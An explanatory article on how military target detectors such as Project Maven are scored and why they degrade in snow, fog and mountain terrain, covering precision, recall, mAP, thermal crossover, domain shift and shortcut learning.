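# Military computer vision in mountains, snow and fog, and false positives in camouflage detection

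## What target detectors do and how their errors are counted

Military target detection uses computer vision to find vehicles, people and equipment in images from drones, aircraft, satellites and ground sensors. Armed forces adopted it because their cameras record far more than their analysts can watch. The detector is a model that marks objects in an image with a box or outline, a class label such as "tank", and a confidence score. A person then usually checks the marks. The detector's error rate depends heavily on where the images were taken, and one that does well over desert may do badly over snow, forest or mountains.

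The figures people most often cite for detection accuracy come from Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that began in 2017 by applying computer vision to drone video. Bloomberg published them in early 2024. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) relays that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven manages closer to 60% and drops to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of the same Bloomberg story, repeats the 60 and the 84 but applies them to "objects" in general. It gives no figure for snow, but notes that the training data leans towards deserts and that success drops elsewhere.

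Detecting tanks and detecting "objects" would be different tests, so the summaries differ on what was measured. Neither gives the sensor (York has only "various types of imaging data"), the number of images, whether soldiers and software looked at the same ones, or what counted as correct. Neither mentions false positives, which are reports of an object where no object of that class is present. A system could find 60% of the tanks while also marking every large rock in the valley as a tank. The human analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, and CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how that corps used its exercises as operational tests of the software, so the comparison may have come from those exercises, though this is a guess.

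Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who has since written a book on Maven, told The Wire China in 2026 that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms, partly because it had no human baseline to compare them with. That gives some reason for caution about the 84% figure. She also said that detection scores fell to between 10 and 30% after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Americans collected new satellite images of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, the vendors retrained their models, and the scores began to rise, though she did not say how far. The 30% figure for snow may come from that episode, but nothing in these accounts connects the two.

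Newer figures have the same gaps. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of yellow ground. It also reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a web page of NGA, the US agency that took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, describes improving the models "to meet or exceed human detection" but gives no figures. The 2024 figures are decent evidence of a large past drop, but we can infer little from them about how any current model would perform in snow.

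### From image to report

A computer stores an image as a grid of pixels, with one number per pixel for a thermal picture and three for a colour one. To train a detector, people draw boxes around objects in a large set of images and label each box. Developers then adjust the network until its boxes and labels come close to the human ones. A single Maven algorithm might need 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*.

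The easiest design to picture is the sliding window, which *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) used to find aircraft and construction machines. A small frame moves across the satellite image, and at each stop a classifier decides what, if anything, the frame contains. Most later detectors process the whole image at once and output hundreds or thousands of candidate boxes, each with a score for each class. Many boxes overlap on the same object, so a clean-up step usually keeps the highest-scoring box and discards its near-duplicates.

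Each remaining box has a score between 0 and 1. These scores can be read as probabilities only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that boxes scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Somebody then sets a confidence threshold, and the user sees only the boxes that score above it. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven's user interface shows such a detection as a yellow box, which a human can validate. If the threshold is 0.30, the analyst doesn't see a box for a tank that scores 0.28, and can't distinguish that tank from one the model didn't score.

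Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first Maven algorithms in Somalia assessed each video frame separately, so the marks flickered on and off, and the analysts soon stopped using the algorithms. Detections in video can also be counted by frame or by object. A truck in view for ten seconds, at 30 frames a second, appears in 300 frames. If the detector marks it in 180 of them, it has found 60% of the truck's appearances and 100% of the trucks. A reported detection rate of 60% is therefore ambiguous unless the report states whether it counts appearances or trucks.

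### Detection, recognition and identification

Military users distinguish between detection, recognition and identification. Detection means finding that something of interest is present. Recognition means telling its type, such as a tank rather than a truck. Identification means naming the exact model, such as a T-72. Computer scientists use "detection" more loosely, for locating an object and assigning it any class label, broad or specific, and journalists use "identify" for all three levels. York's soldiers who "identify a tank" are recognising one in the military sense.

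The level a mission needs depends on what else could be in the picture. In the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss an argument Manson heard while reporting, that in a stretch of sea cleared of civilian shipping it may be enough for an algorithm to show that something is there, even if it cannot tell which ship. Nobody would accept that standard in a city.

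Each level also has its own typical mistakes. The excavator detector in *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* had a precision of 81%, meaning that about a fifth of its reports were wrong. Many of the wrong reports were ground graders, which are also large yellow vehicles and look similar. Most of the errors would not have counted as errors for someone who only wanted to locate heavy machinery. When the researchers retrained the classifier with graders and false detections as separate classes, precision rose to 91%.

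High scores at the finest level can mislead in the other direction. *Deep Learning for End-to-End Automatic Target Recognition from Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2018) reports 99.55% accuracy (2,409 of 2,420) at telling apart ten vehicle types in radar images, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks. But the test images for that figure were "target chips", small pictures that each contain a target, so the network only had to choose among the ten types. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well it would find a tank in a whole valley, where the right answer is usually "no target".

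### One image, twelve reports

A detector might make 12 reports on an image of two square kilometres of ground containing 10 vehicles. A report counts as correct if its box lies over a real vehicle and its label is right. If 8 reports are correct, the other 4 are false positives, and the detector has missed 2 vehicles.

Recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of reports that are real objects, here 8 of 12, or 67%. The false alarm rate is the number of false positives per unit searched, here 4 over two square kilometres, or 2 per square kilometre. It can also be given per image or per flight hour, so readers need the unit to interpret it.

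The level of detail required changes the score for the same output. Suppose two of the four false positives were boxes on the two "missed" vehicles, labelled with the wrong type. If the detector is scored only on whether a vehicle is present, it has found all 10, so recall is 100% and precision is 83%.

So does the threshold. Go back to the stricter count and sort the 12 reports by confidence. Say the first four are correct, the fifth is false, the sixth and seventh are correct, the eighth is false, and correct and false alternate from there. Raising the threshold cuts the list from the bottom:

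| Threshold | Reports shown | Correct | False positives | Recall | Precision | False positives per km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 8 | 4 | 80% | 67% | 2 |
| Medium | 7 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 86% | 0.5 |
| High | 4 | 4 | 0 | 40% | 100% | 0 |

All three rows describe the same model. If a vendor quotes 80% recall and 100% precision for it, each figure is correct, but they come from different rows. Precision also falls in scenes where targets are rare, even if the detector's behavior doesn't change.

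Researchers who want one number that does not hang on a threshold use mean average precision, or mAP. For a single class, the calculation goes down the sorted list and notes the precision each time it reaches another correct report. In the example that gives 1.00 four times, then 5/6, 6/7, 7/9 and 8/11. The two vehicles the detector never found count as zero. The average over all 10 is 0.72, the average precision for that class. Averaging over classes gives mAP, so if the model also looks for trucks and scores 0.50 on them, its mAP is 0.61. (Benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth the precision values; here it makes no difference to the second decimal.)

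The score also depends on how closely a predicted box must match the true one. The usual measure divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. A box 10 pixels square that is 3 pixels too far to one side scores 0.54, which passes if the required overlap is 0.5 but fails if it is 0.75. A box 40 pixels square with the same 3-pixel error scores 0.86 and passes both. Errors too small for an analyst to notice can therefore lower the score for small, distant targets, and an mAP reported without its overlap requirement is hard to compare with other mAP figures. Even when the requirement is given, mAP combines every row of the table above, although a soldier using the detector works under the conditions of only one row.

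"Accuracy", the term most press reports use, is the least helpful measure. Strictly, it is the share of all decisions that are right, including decisions that nothing is there. If a sliding window stops at 10,000 places and 10 of them hold vehicles, a detector that never reports anything is 99.9% accurate.

Some of the confusion about Maven probably comes from how errors are counted. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays a report that, within about a week of combat trials, the first algorithm could identify people, vehicles and building types with about 80% accuracy. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, writes that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. The two accounts may describe different deployments, since the magazine places its algorithm in the Middle East and Kraus is writing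 about Somalia. But both could be true of the same deployment, because a detector that finds 8 of 10 vehicles and adds 9 false positives has 80% recall and 47% precision. Kuntz's *Artificial Intelligence and War* lists the user's interpretation of a result among the main sources of error in military AI. An officer who hears "80% accurate" and assumes that four in five of this detector's detections are correct would be making such an error.

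The figure of ten incorrect detections per square kilometre may be the most useful published Maven number for a planner, because it can be scaled to the area being searched. An area of ten kilometres by ten would produce 1,000 false reports at that rate. The figure is given without a detection threshold or recall, so readers can't judge whether the number of targets found justified that many false reports.

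### Domain shift, and two meanings of "high altitude"

All of these measures describe a detector's performance on a particular set of images. Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on (the source domain) and the data it meets in use (the target domain). Jack Shanahan, the general who first directed Maven, said in Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) that once deployed, the algorithm is "flying against a different environment than it was trained on". His examples were mild (more scrub, fewer buildings, some unfamiliar animals), but he still wanted the first five days of a deployment set aside for refining the model.

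Military models are more exposed to this than most. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) points out that developers judge vision models mainly on a finite set of test samples, and that operational military data is lower in quality and covers a much smaller range of environments than civilian data. If the test images come from the same few places as the training images, a high score measures performance only in those places.

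Describing a shift means listing the operating conditions, which are the factors that affect performance, such as snow cover, visibility, range, sensor, time of day and the state of the object. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), a paper on using image generators to help train military detectors, gives some idea of which conditions developers think to vary. Its caption instructions list desert sand, muddy fields, rocky ground, snow-covered areas, rain, dust storms and fog, but not high ground.

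Several conditions often change together, as they did for Maven in Ukraine. Manson told Bateman that in early 2022 the AI was not adapted "to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks", and she has said elsewhere that it could not handle tanks with their turrets blown off. Snow alone therefore cannot explain the fall in Ukraine. Scores also fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where there was no snow. If those percentages are at all comparable, unfamiliarity caused much of the fall in Ukraine, and snow perhaps caused less.

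Writers use "high-altitude" to mean either the elevation of the terrain or the flight height, which is the distance from the sensor down to the ground beneath it. "High ground" is a clearer term for the first. A drone 100 metres above a plateau at 3,000 metres is over high ground at a low flight height. *A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022) reports that its drone could detect a person from a height of at most 27 metres, or 24 metres with falling snow added to the images. These are flight heights, so they are not evidence of how well the drone would detect people in mountains.

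The two interact, though, because height above the ground largely determines how many pixels a target covers when the camera looks straight down. An aircraft holding level at 4,000 metres above the sea is 2,000 metres above a valley floor at 2,000 metres, but only 500 metres above a ridge at 3,500. With the same camera and zoom, a truck on the ridge is four times as many pixels long as it would be in the valley. A test report that gives a single "altitude" for such a flight omits the changing height above the ground, which is the figure that most affects detection.

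## What snow, fog and high ground do to an image

Fog and falling snow reduce the contrast between an object and its surroundings. Settled snow changes the surroundings and often covers part of the object. On high ground, both the light and the distance to objects vary within a single image. Most of these changes follow from fairly simple physics, so a tester can estimate them before running any model.

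### Fog and the contrast law

Contrast is the difference in brightness between an object and its background, divided by the brightness of the background. Fog lowers contrast because its droplets scatter some of the object's light out of the line of sight and scatter daylight from elsewhere into it. This added light, called airlight, brightens a dark object until it matches the sky behind. *Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter of the World Meteorological Organization's guide to weather measurement, notes that most of the airlight comes from the part of the path near the observer.

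If the fog and the daylight are even along the path, contrast falls exponentially with distance, a relationship that Koschmieder established in 1924:

C(R) = C0 exp(−bR)

Here C0 is the contrast close up, R is the distance, and b is the extinction coefficient, the rate at which the air removes light from a beam. Visibility, V, is the distance at which the contrast of a black object against the sky drops to the lowest level an observer can see. Koschmieder put that level at 2%, so exp(−bV) = 0.02 and V = 3.912/b.

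When visibility is 1 km, the extinction coefficient b is 3.912 per kilometre, so a truck 500 m away keeps exp(−3.912 × 0.5), or 14%, of its contrast. If a camera whose values are proportional to brightness shows the truck as 100 grey levels darker than the sky in clear air, it now shows a difference of 14 levels. At 1 km the difference is 2 levels, which sensor noise can easily hide. Software can stretch the 14 levels back to 100, but this also multiplies the noise by about seven.

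Weather instruments use a different limit, the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original value, according to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*. That makes V about 3.0/b. If the 1 km in the example came from such an instrument, 22% of the contrast would remain at 500 m, more than 1.5 times as much as under the other limit, so a test report needs to state which limit it uses. WMO lists published thresholds for people from 0.77% to 20%, and a network may lose an object well before or after a person does, so neither limit can be taken as a detector's.

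R is the distance along the line of sight, so contrast also depends on the camera's tilt. With 1 km visibility, an image taken straight down from a drone 250 m above the ground keeps 38% of the contrast. If the camera points 30 degrees below the horizontal, the ground at the centre of the image is 500 m away and keeps 14%.

The law also assumes that the background is the sky at the horizon, but from the air the background is usually the ground. Snow under an overcast sky is about as bright as the sky, so the law still works reasonably well. Over dark forest, airlight brightens the background along with the object, and the contrast drops faster. If the forest is a fifth as bright as the horizon sky, only about 3% of the original contrast remains at 500 m. The difference in brightness between the object and the forest still falls to 14% of its original value, but contrast is that difference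 divided by the brightness of the background, which is now much higher.

The assumption that fog is even often fails in mountains. Radiation fog, which forms overnight, frequently flows into valleys and low ground, according to *Light Transmission in Fog* (2019). EUMeTrain, a training site for satellite meteorology, describes valley fog in satellite images as having branching edges that follow the height contours. A drone's image might therefore show a clear hillside while fog hides a road in the same frame. The nearest visibility report may not match the conditions at either place. Under WMO's guide, human observers judge visibility from about 1.5 m above the ground and, where it differs by direction, put the lower value in routine weather messages.

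### Infrared in haze, fog and falling snow

Visible light has wavelengths of about 0.4 to 0.7 micrometres. Thermal cameras work at 3 to 5 micrometres (mid-wave infrared) or roughly 8 to 14 (long-wave). Particles much smaller than the wavelength scatter little light, while much larger ones scatter all wavelengths about equally. Haze particles are mostly smaller than a micrometre, so thermal radiation passes through haze fairly easily. *Light Transmission in Fog* gives larger typical diameters for fog droplets: 1 to 10 micrometres in radiation fog and 10 to 20 in advection fog, which forms when warm, moist air moves over a cold surface. Two fogs that look equally thick to the eye can therefore differ a lot in a thermal image.

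In *Optical sensing during low visibility conditions*, Steinvall, Svedbrand and Svensson (2019) pointed cameras for visible light and several infrared bands at contrast boards 0.5, 1 and 2 km away in natural haze, fog and precipitation. They report that long wavelengths get through haze and small-droplet fog better than short ones, but that wavelength makes little difference in rain, snow or dense fog.

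In *An Analysis of Infrared and Visible Atmospheric Extinction Measurements in Europe*, Shields (1981) analysed hourly readings from a Dutch air base over three three-month periods. In haze, particles added only 0.01 to 0.02 per kilometre to the thermal extinction coefficient. In mist and fog the median was about 0.1, but about a tenth of the readings exceeded 1. Over one kilometre, an extinction of 0.1 leaves 90% of the thermal signal and 1 leaves 37%. At 10, which some readings reached, practically nothing remains. The data are preliminary. The mist category also includes air with a visibility of almost 3 km, so extinction in dense fog alone would probably be higher.

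Shields also found that visible extinction and humidity together could not predict which mists would block infrared, and that the worst spells were short enough that an hourly reading could miss them. Gimmestad, Winchester and Lee (1981), in *Measurements Of Infrared And Visible Extinction In Adverse Weather*, took readings every minute and found a fairly regular relationship between infrared and visible extinction as each fog formed, matured and cleared. A tester who logs both bands every minute would have a better chance of explaining why a detector lost a target and found it again ten minutes later.

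Some sources give a more favourable account of thermal cameras. *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras* (2018) concludes that even very dense fog does not significantly affect thermal transmission. The fog it models halves visible light in about a metre, which corresponds to a visibility of under 6 metres. Fog this dense is an odd case to generalise from, and the outdoor measurements should count for more. The paper also warns that condensation on the lens can ruin the picture even when the air is fairly transparent, because thermal radiation cannot pass far through liquid water.

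Rivera Velázquez, Khoudour and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Thermal Imaging Performance under Extreme Foggy Conditions*, tested long-wave cameras in a French fog chamber and judged the two with the narrowest fields of view suitable for object detection down to a visibility of 13 metres. ADASKY made the cameras, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper. The targets stood only 10 to 25 metres away. The contrast law depends only on the ratio of distance to visibility, so the result might hold at several hundred metres in thinner fog. But a pedestrian at 500 m covers far fewer pixels, and natural droplets may differ from those in the chamber, so the test is decent evidence for a convoy driver's camera but weak evidence for a drone's.

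Snowflakes are far larger than any of these wavelengths, so infrared has no such advantage in falling snow and may even do slightly worse than visible light. In *Visible And Infrared Extinction And Precipitation Rate In Falling Snow*, Seagraves (1983) describes measurements in which extinction rises with wavelength when there is no fog mixed in. Part of that rise may come from the instruments. In *Multi-Wavelength Transmittance Through Falling Snow*, Hutt, Bissonnette and St. Germain (1989) measured along a 540-metre path and found that the apparent extinction also depended on the geometry of the equipment, which they attributed to scattered light reaching the receiver.

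*Measurements of the effect of falling snow on imaging with infrared cameras* (van Rheenen, Heen and colleagues, 2006) found better visibility in the mid-wave infrared band than in the long-wave band. Drones often carry long-wave cameras, and all five drone datasets used in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) are long-wave.

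Terms such as "moderate snow" describe visibility only roughly. US observers call snow light if visibility is at least three quarters of a mile (1.2 km) and heavy if it is a quarter of a mile (0.4 km) or less, as Rasmussen, Landolt and colleagues (2009) explain in *Evaluation of the Use of Visibility to Estimate Snowfall Rate*. A gauge that measures snowfall as melted water cannot replace a visibility reading. *The estimation of snowfall rate using visibility* reports that visibility at a given snowfall rate typically varies by a factor of 3 to 10, depending on the storm, because crystals differ in shape, wetness and how much they clump.

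Blowing snow also departs from the contrast law, which treats the air as a uniform haze. *Light attenuation and visibility in blowing snow* attributes some of the loss of visibility to flakes large enough to see individually. In a video, a flake near the lens can cover a distant truck in one frame and miss it in the next, so combining several frames may reveal a truck that is hidden in one of them.

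### Lying snow

Fresh snow reflects 80 to 90% of visible light, while dark paint, soil and conifers reflect perhaps 5 to 20%. Most cameras automatically set their exposure so that the picture averages to mid-grey, the tone of a surface reflecting about 18%. If snow reflecting 90% fills the frame, the camera cuts the exposure to a fifth of what it would use over mid-grey ground, and a dark green vehicle in the scene is darkened by the same factor. Its outline against the snow is very clear, but its wheels, hatches and turret are nearly black, which probably harms recognition more than detection. Raising the exposure brings the details back, but the snow turns pure white and the tracks and faint shadows on it disappear.

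Snow on an object makes it harder to see. A layer 10 cm deep lets through only a few percent of visible light, and light reflected by the paint beneath has to pass back through the snow, so almost none reaches the camera. The image shows a white shape on a white background, with some dark sides and a shadow if the sun is out. *Nordic Vehicle Dataset (NVD)* (Mokayed, Sozos and colleagues, 2023), based on drone footage of cars in northern Sweden, notes that snowy cars in low light are hard to spot from the air even for the human eye.

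White objects do not match snow in every band. Snow reflects much less in short-wave infrared (1 to 2.5 micrometres) than in visible light. O'Brien and Koh (1981), in *Near-Infrared Reflectance of Snow-Covered Substrates*, a US Army laboratory report, studied snow over winter wheat and other ground in six bands from 0.81 to 1.80 micrometres. A white vehicle that blends in with the snow in a colour picture may stand out in one of these bands, so a result from one camera may not hold for another.

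A snowdrift against a vehicle hides its wheels and lower hull, and the visible part may have the proportions of a different vehicle or a boulder. A thawing snowfield creates the reverse problem, because it fills with dark, sharp-edged patches of rock and soil, many of them the size of a car, that a detector can mistake for vehicles. A test in deep, unbroken snow includes few of these patches, so it could underestimate the false alarm rate in spring.

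Vehicles also leave tracks, which in fresh snow can be easier to see than the vehicle and remain after it has gone. Winter shadows can be larger than the objects that cast them. With the sun 10 degrees above the horizon, a truck 2.5 m high casts a shadow 14 m long on level ground. People who label images should agree in advance whether the bounding box includes the shadow, since that choice can change the measured overlap more than any detector error.

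### Heat, and the hours when it stops helping

A thermal camera records the radiation that surfaces give off, which depends mainly on their temperature. Snow cannot get warmer than 0 °C, so a vehicle with a running engine usually stands out against it. A dark rock face also stands out after a few hours of sun, and on a spring afternoon rocks may be the hottest things in the picture. If the camera automatically scales its brightness to the hottest and coldest surfaces, the rocks take up the bright end of the scale, and a slightly warm truck appears as a grey patch close in brightness to the snow.

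A colour image is a poor guide to how the same scene will look in a thermal image. Eker and colleagues note that a thermal image depends partly on engine heat, reflections, heat retained by different materials and the weather of the preceding hours, which a colour camera mostly can't record. For example, two identical trucks parked side by side can look quite different in a thermal image if one has a cold engine and the other arrived ten minutes ago.

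An object and its background also warm and cool at different rates, so at some point their temperatures are equal and the object has little or no thermal contrast. This is called thermal crossover, and on a sunny day it typically happens twice, once in the morning and once around evening. Suppose a parked vehicle's steel hull warms steadily from −12 °C at 6 a.m. to 6 °C at noon, while the ground around it warms steadily from −8 °C to 0 °C. The hull gains 3 degrees an hour and the ground about 1.3, so their temperatures meet at about 8:24 and stay within one degree of each other for about 70 minutes. The hull is colder than the ground before the crossover and warmer after it, so it changes from a dark shape to a bright one during the morning.

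Low thermal contrast can also last all day. Cloud, wind and falling snow reduce the temperature differences that sunshine creates. A cold vehicle beside melting snow, in air just above freezing, may have hardly any contrast from morning to night. Rivera Velázquez and colleagues regarded the stationary electric car in their fog chamber as a worst case because it was close to the temperature of the air. One of their heated test plates was at 30 °C, which was also the average temperature of the chamber's tunnel section. Against that section, the plate would have had almost no thermal contrast even in clear air.

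A thermal test flown only at midday, or only with engines running, leaves out the conditions in which the camera is least useful. Flights from before dawn until after sunset, with at least one target vehicle whose engine has been off overnight, would include them.

### Slopes, shadow and changing range

Pixel size, the width of ground that one pixel covers, is proportional to the drone's height above the ground when the camera looks straight down. Some of the videos by Mokayed and colleagues have a pixel size of 22.2 cm at 250 m. If the drone stays level while the ground beneath it rises by 150 m, its height above the ground falls to 100 m and the pixel size falls to 22.2 × 100/250, or 8.9 cm. The length of a 4.5 m car then grows from 20 pixels to 51, and the car's area in the image grows more than sixfold.

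Both cars can be in the same picture. With this camera's field of view, a slope of about 27 degrees, which is steep but not unusual for a mountainside, would put ground 250 m below the drone at one edge of the frame and ground 100 m below it at the other. On flat ground, cars of one model would all be about the same size in such a picture, and some software relies on this. Mokayed and colleagues estimated flight height as H = fL/l, where f is the focal length, L the true diagonal of a car and l the average diagonal of the boxes in the frame. On this slope, the average would fall between 20 and 51 pixels and give a height that was wrong for both cars.

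When a tilted camera looks out over a plain, objects near the top of the picture are further away and look smaller. If the far side of a valley fills the top of the picture instead, objects there may be no further away than those at the bottom.

The slope also changes which side of an object the camera sees. A camera on a ridge looks down on roofs, while one in the valley looks up at sides and undersides. Seen from straight above, a truck pointing up a 30-degree slope appears 13% shorter than on the flat. The camera can't see some of the ground behind spurs and in gullies, which soldiers call dead ground. If a test counts vehicles there as misses, its miss rate depends on the flight path as much as on the detector. The false alarm rate per square kilometre should likewise use only the area the camera could see.

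Mountains block direct sunlight for much of a winter day. Shaded ground still gets light from the sky, but often only about a tenth as much as the sunlit snow beside it. A truck in the shade that reflects a ninth as much light as snow would then be about 90 times darker than the sunlit snow, and few exposure settings record both well. The edge of the shadow also moves during the day, so flights over the same valley at 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. can produce rather different images. Cloud can change a scene much faster, because a cloud passing over a ridge is fog at ground level and can cover or uncover a target within minutes.

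### What the aircraft and the radar can do

Thin air, cold, ice and wind affect the images indirectly, by limiting where and for how long a drone can fly. At 3,000 m the air has about three quarters of its sea-level density, so a drone needs more power for the same lift. Cold batteries deliver less energy, and ice adds weight and distorts the wings and propellers. The drone that Mokayed and colleagues used weighs 1.2 kg and cruises at 13 metres a second. A headwind of that speed, which is common on ridges, would hold it still over the ground. Crews may fly higher above the terrain for safety, which makes targets smaller in the image, or make fewer passes, which leaves fewer chances to find them.

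Radar works in darkness and through most fog, but mountains distort its images. An imaging radar places objects according to their distance from the antenna. The top of a steep slope can be closer to the antenna than the bottom, so it appears shifted towards the radar and on top of whatever lies in front of it. This effect, called layover, can mix the echo of a vehicle in the valley with that of the hillside above. Slopes that face away from the radar may return no signal. Dry snow is fairly transparent at many radar wavelengths, but the liquid water in wet snow absorbs the signal, so the same snowfield can look different after a warm afternoon.

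### Recording the operating conditions

A tester needs to record these conditions for the training images, the test and the place of use, because a gap in the record can hide a domain shift. Standard weather reports are not enough on their own. WMO treats present weather and the state of the ground mainly as qualitative descriptions, so a report may mention snow without giving the amount on the vehicles. Estimating visibility from the test images is also risky. *Feasibility study of fog detection and visibility*, by the Dutch weather service KNMI, tried this using the contrast of two objects in camera pictures. The method did fairly well on a clear day but significantly overestimated visibility on a foggy one, because too few dark objects were still in view. It is better to measure visibility with an instrument near the target, ideally with a second one higher up the slope.

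Mokayed and colleagues list flight height, snow and cloud for each of their 22 videos, which is more than most datasets offer. But they filmed every video with at least 1 cm of fresh snow from 250 m, and the rest from 200 m or lower. If a detector did worse on the snowier videos, part of the reason could be that cars look smaller from higher up.

The table uses the entries from their list of videos as an example of a source domain. "Not listed" means that the list has no entry for that condition. The last column is for the tester's own conditions, and a second copy of the table can hold the conditions of the test itself.

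| Condition | What to record | Example: Mokayed and colleagues | Place of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Metres, minute by minute; 2% or 5% limit; position of the instrument | Not listed | |
| Fog, haze or cloud in the line of sight | Type; height of its top and base; whether the sensor is above, in or below it | Not listed | |
| Falling or blowing snow | Visibility through it; wet or dry; wind | Not listed | |
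| Snow on the ground | Depth; fresh or old; share of bare ground; tracks | None to 10–15 cm, mostly fresh where deeper than 1 cm | |
| Snow on the object | Share of the surface covered; depth of burial | Not listed | |
| Light | Date and time; height and direction of the sun; cloud; share of the scene in shadow | Cloud only: clear to overcast | |
| Sensor | Wavelength band; resolution; exposure or gain setting; state of the lens | 1920 × 1080 or 3840 × 2160 video | |
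| Temperature | Air, ground and object; time since the engine last ran | Not listed | |
| Terrain | Elevation; slope; share of the area hidden from the sensor | Not listed | |
| Flight height and range | Lowest and highest value above the ground beneath; distance along the line of sight | Flight height 120–250 m; range not listed | |
| Viewing angle | Degrees below the horizontal | Not listed | |
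| Size in the image | Pixel size; smallest and largest object length in pixels | Pixel size 11.1–22.2 cm | |
| Object | Type; parked or moving; intact or damaged | Cars; state not listed | |
| Aircraft | Wind; icing; flight time achieved; number of passes | Not listed | |

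## Why a trained model fails on unfamiliar terrain

Developers normally stop adjusting a network once training ends, so a detector used over a snowfield still applies rules learned from other terrain. A completed table of operating conditions will show that the target domain differs from the source domain. How much the difference matters depends on what kind it is and on which features of the training images the network relies on.

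### Inputs, frequencies and meanings

Sometimes the kind of input images changes, but the correct label for any given image does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift. For example, fog changes the pixels in an image of a tank, but the correct label is still "tank". A perfect detector would be unaffected, but a network only approximates the correct labels, and it does so well only for images that resemble its training set.

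Under label shift, each class looks the same but becomes more or less common. Suppose a dark, angular patch turns up 20 times as often in pictures of trucks as in pictures of rocks. If the training set holds equal numbers of trucks and rocks, 20 out of 21 such patches are trucks, and a well-calibrated network gives each one a truck probability of about 0.95. On a mountainside with 100 rocks for every truck, the odds are 20 to 100, so only one such patch in six is a truck. The network still gives each patch a probability of about 0.95, because the patches look the same.

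In real datasets, the mix of objects can also differ between training and test images. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime street scenes and tested them on a separate dataset of fog, rain, snow and night. Trucks make up about 4% of the labelled objects in the training images, 14% in the fog images and less than 1% in the night images.

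Concept shift, a change in the right label for the same image, is harder to deal with. In summer training images, a smooth, rounded mound is always ground, so its label is "background". After heavy snow, a mound of the same shape may be a parked truck, and the right label for nearly the same pixels is then "vehicle". More summer images would not help, because the mounds in them would also be labeled "background". If x is the image and y is its label, covariate shift changes p(x), label shift changes p(y), and concept shift changes p(y|x), the probability of a label given the image.

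A mountain winter can easily bring new inputs, new frequencies and a concept shift all at once, and a tester needs different evidence to detect each. Unlabelled pictures of the target area are enough to reveal new inputs, and a count of what is there reveals new frequencies. To find a concept shift, the tester needs someone who knows what lies under the snow to label the mounds.

### What training fixes inside the network

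The early layers of a detector respond to edges and simple textures, and later layers combine these responses into parts and objects. Many networks rescale the responses between layers using batch normalisation, which subtracts the average response and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread. When the detector is in use, both figures normally come from the training images.

Suppose one edge filter's responses averaged 10 in training, with a standard deviation of 5. The side of a truck gives a response of 25, which is normalized to (25 − 10)/5 = 3, far above average. In fog that leaves 14% of the contrast, as in the earlier example, the same edge gives 3.5, which is normalized to −1.3. In training, a value that low would have come from smooth ground. If fog weakened every response equally and engineers recalculated the average and standard deviation from foggy images, they would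 get 1.4 and 0.7, which would return the truck's edge to 3 but also amplify the sensor noise.

Correcting brightness and contrast may not be enough. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, broke images from several infrared datasets down into coarse and fine wave patterns. The patterns were about equally strong in each dataset, and the datasets differed mainly in how the patterns lined up. Such a correction would not remove that difference. The researchers also argue that a network is more likely to learn the quirks of its dataset when targets are very small, because such targets are so indistinct.

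Training also limits the object sizes that a network handles well. Detectors shrink the image layer by layer, often to grids with one cell for every 8, 16 or 32 pixels. They use the finer grids for smaller objects. On the mountain slope described earlier, one car was 20 pixels long, or two and a half cells of the finest grid, and another was 51 pixels long, or more than six cells. If all the training images came from one height over a plain, where every car was about 20 pixels long, the layers that handle larger objects would have few cars to train on. The detector might then miss the bigger, clearer car on the ridge but find the small one in the valley. Developers often resize images at random during training to reduce this problem.

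### Shortcuts and the story of the tanks

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the object. If nearly all the vehicles in a training set stand on roads, the model will give a higher score to whatever is next to a road's edges. It can then miss vehicles on an unbroken snowfield and produce false positives on boulders beside cleared roads. Surface texture is part of the object, but it is also unreliable because a few centimetres of snow can hide it while leaving the outline almost intact. Mahin and colleagues cite earlier work which found that relying on texture makes networks less robust and that training them to use shape helps.

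The best-known example of a shortcut is a story about tanks. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees, using 100 photographs with tanks and 100 without. The researchers kept half of the photographs out of training, and the network sorted those correctly too, but it did no better than chance on a new set. The photographer had taken all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

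The logic holds whether or not this happened. In all 200 pictures, tanks appeared only under cloud and empty woods only in sunshine, so a rule for detecting tanks and a rule for detecting clouds would label every picture the same way. Holding back half of the pictures for testing cannot separate the two rules, because that half has the same flaw. Only pictures of tanks in sunshine or empty woods under cloud could separate them, and the set contained neither. A team could easily make the same mistake with snow by filming vehicles during a January exercise and collecting its empty scenes in October.

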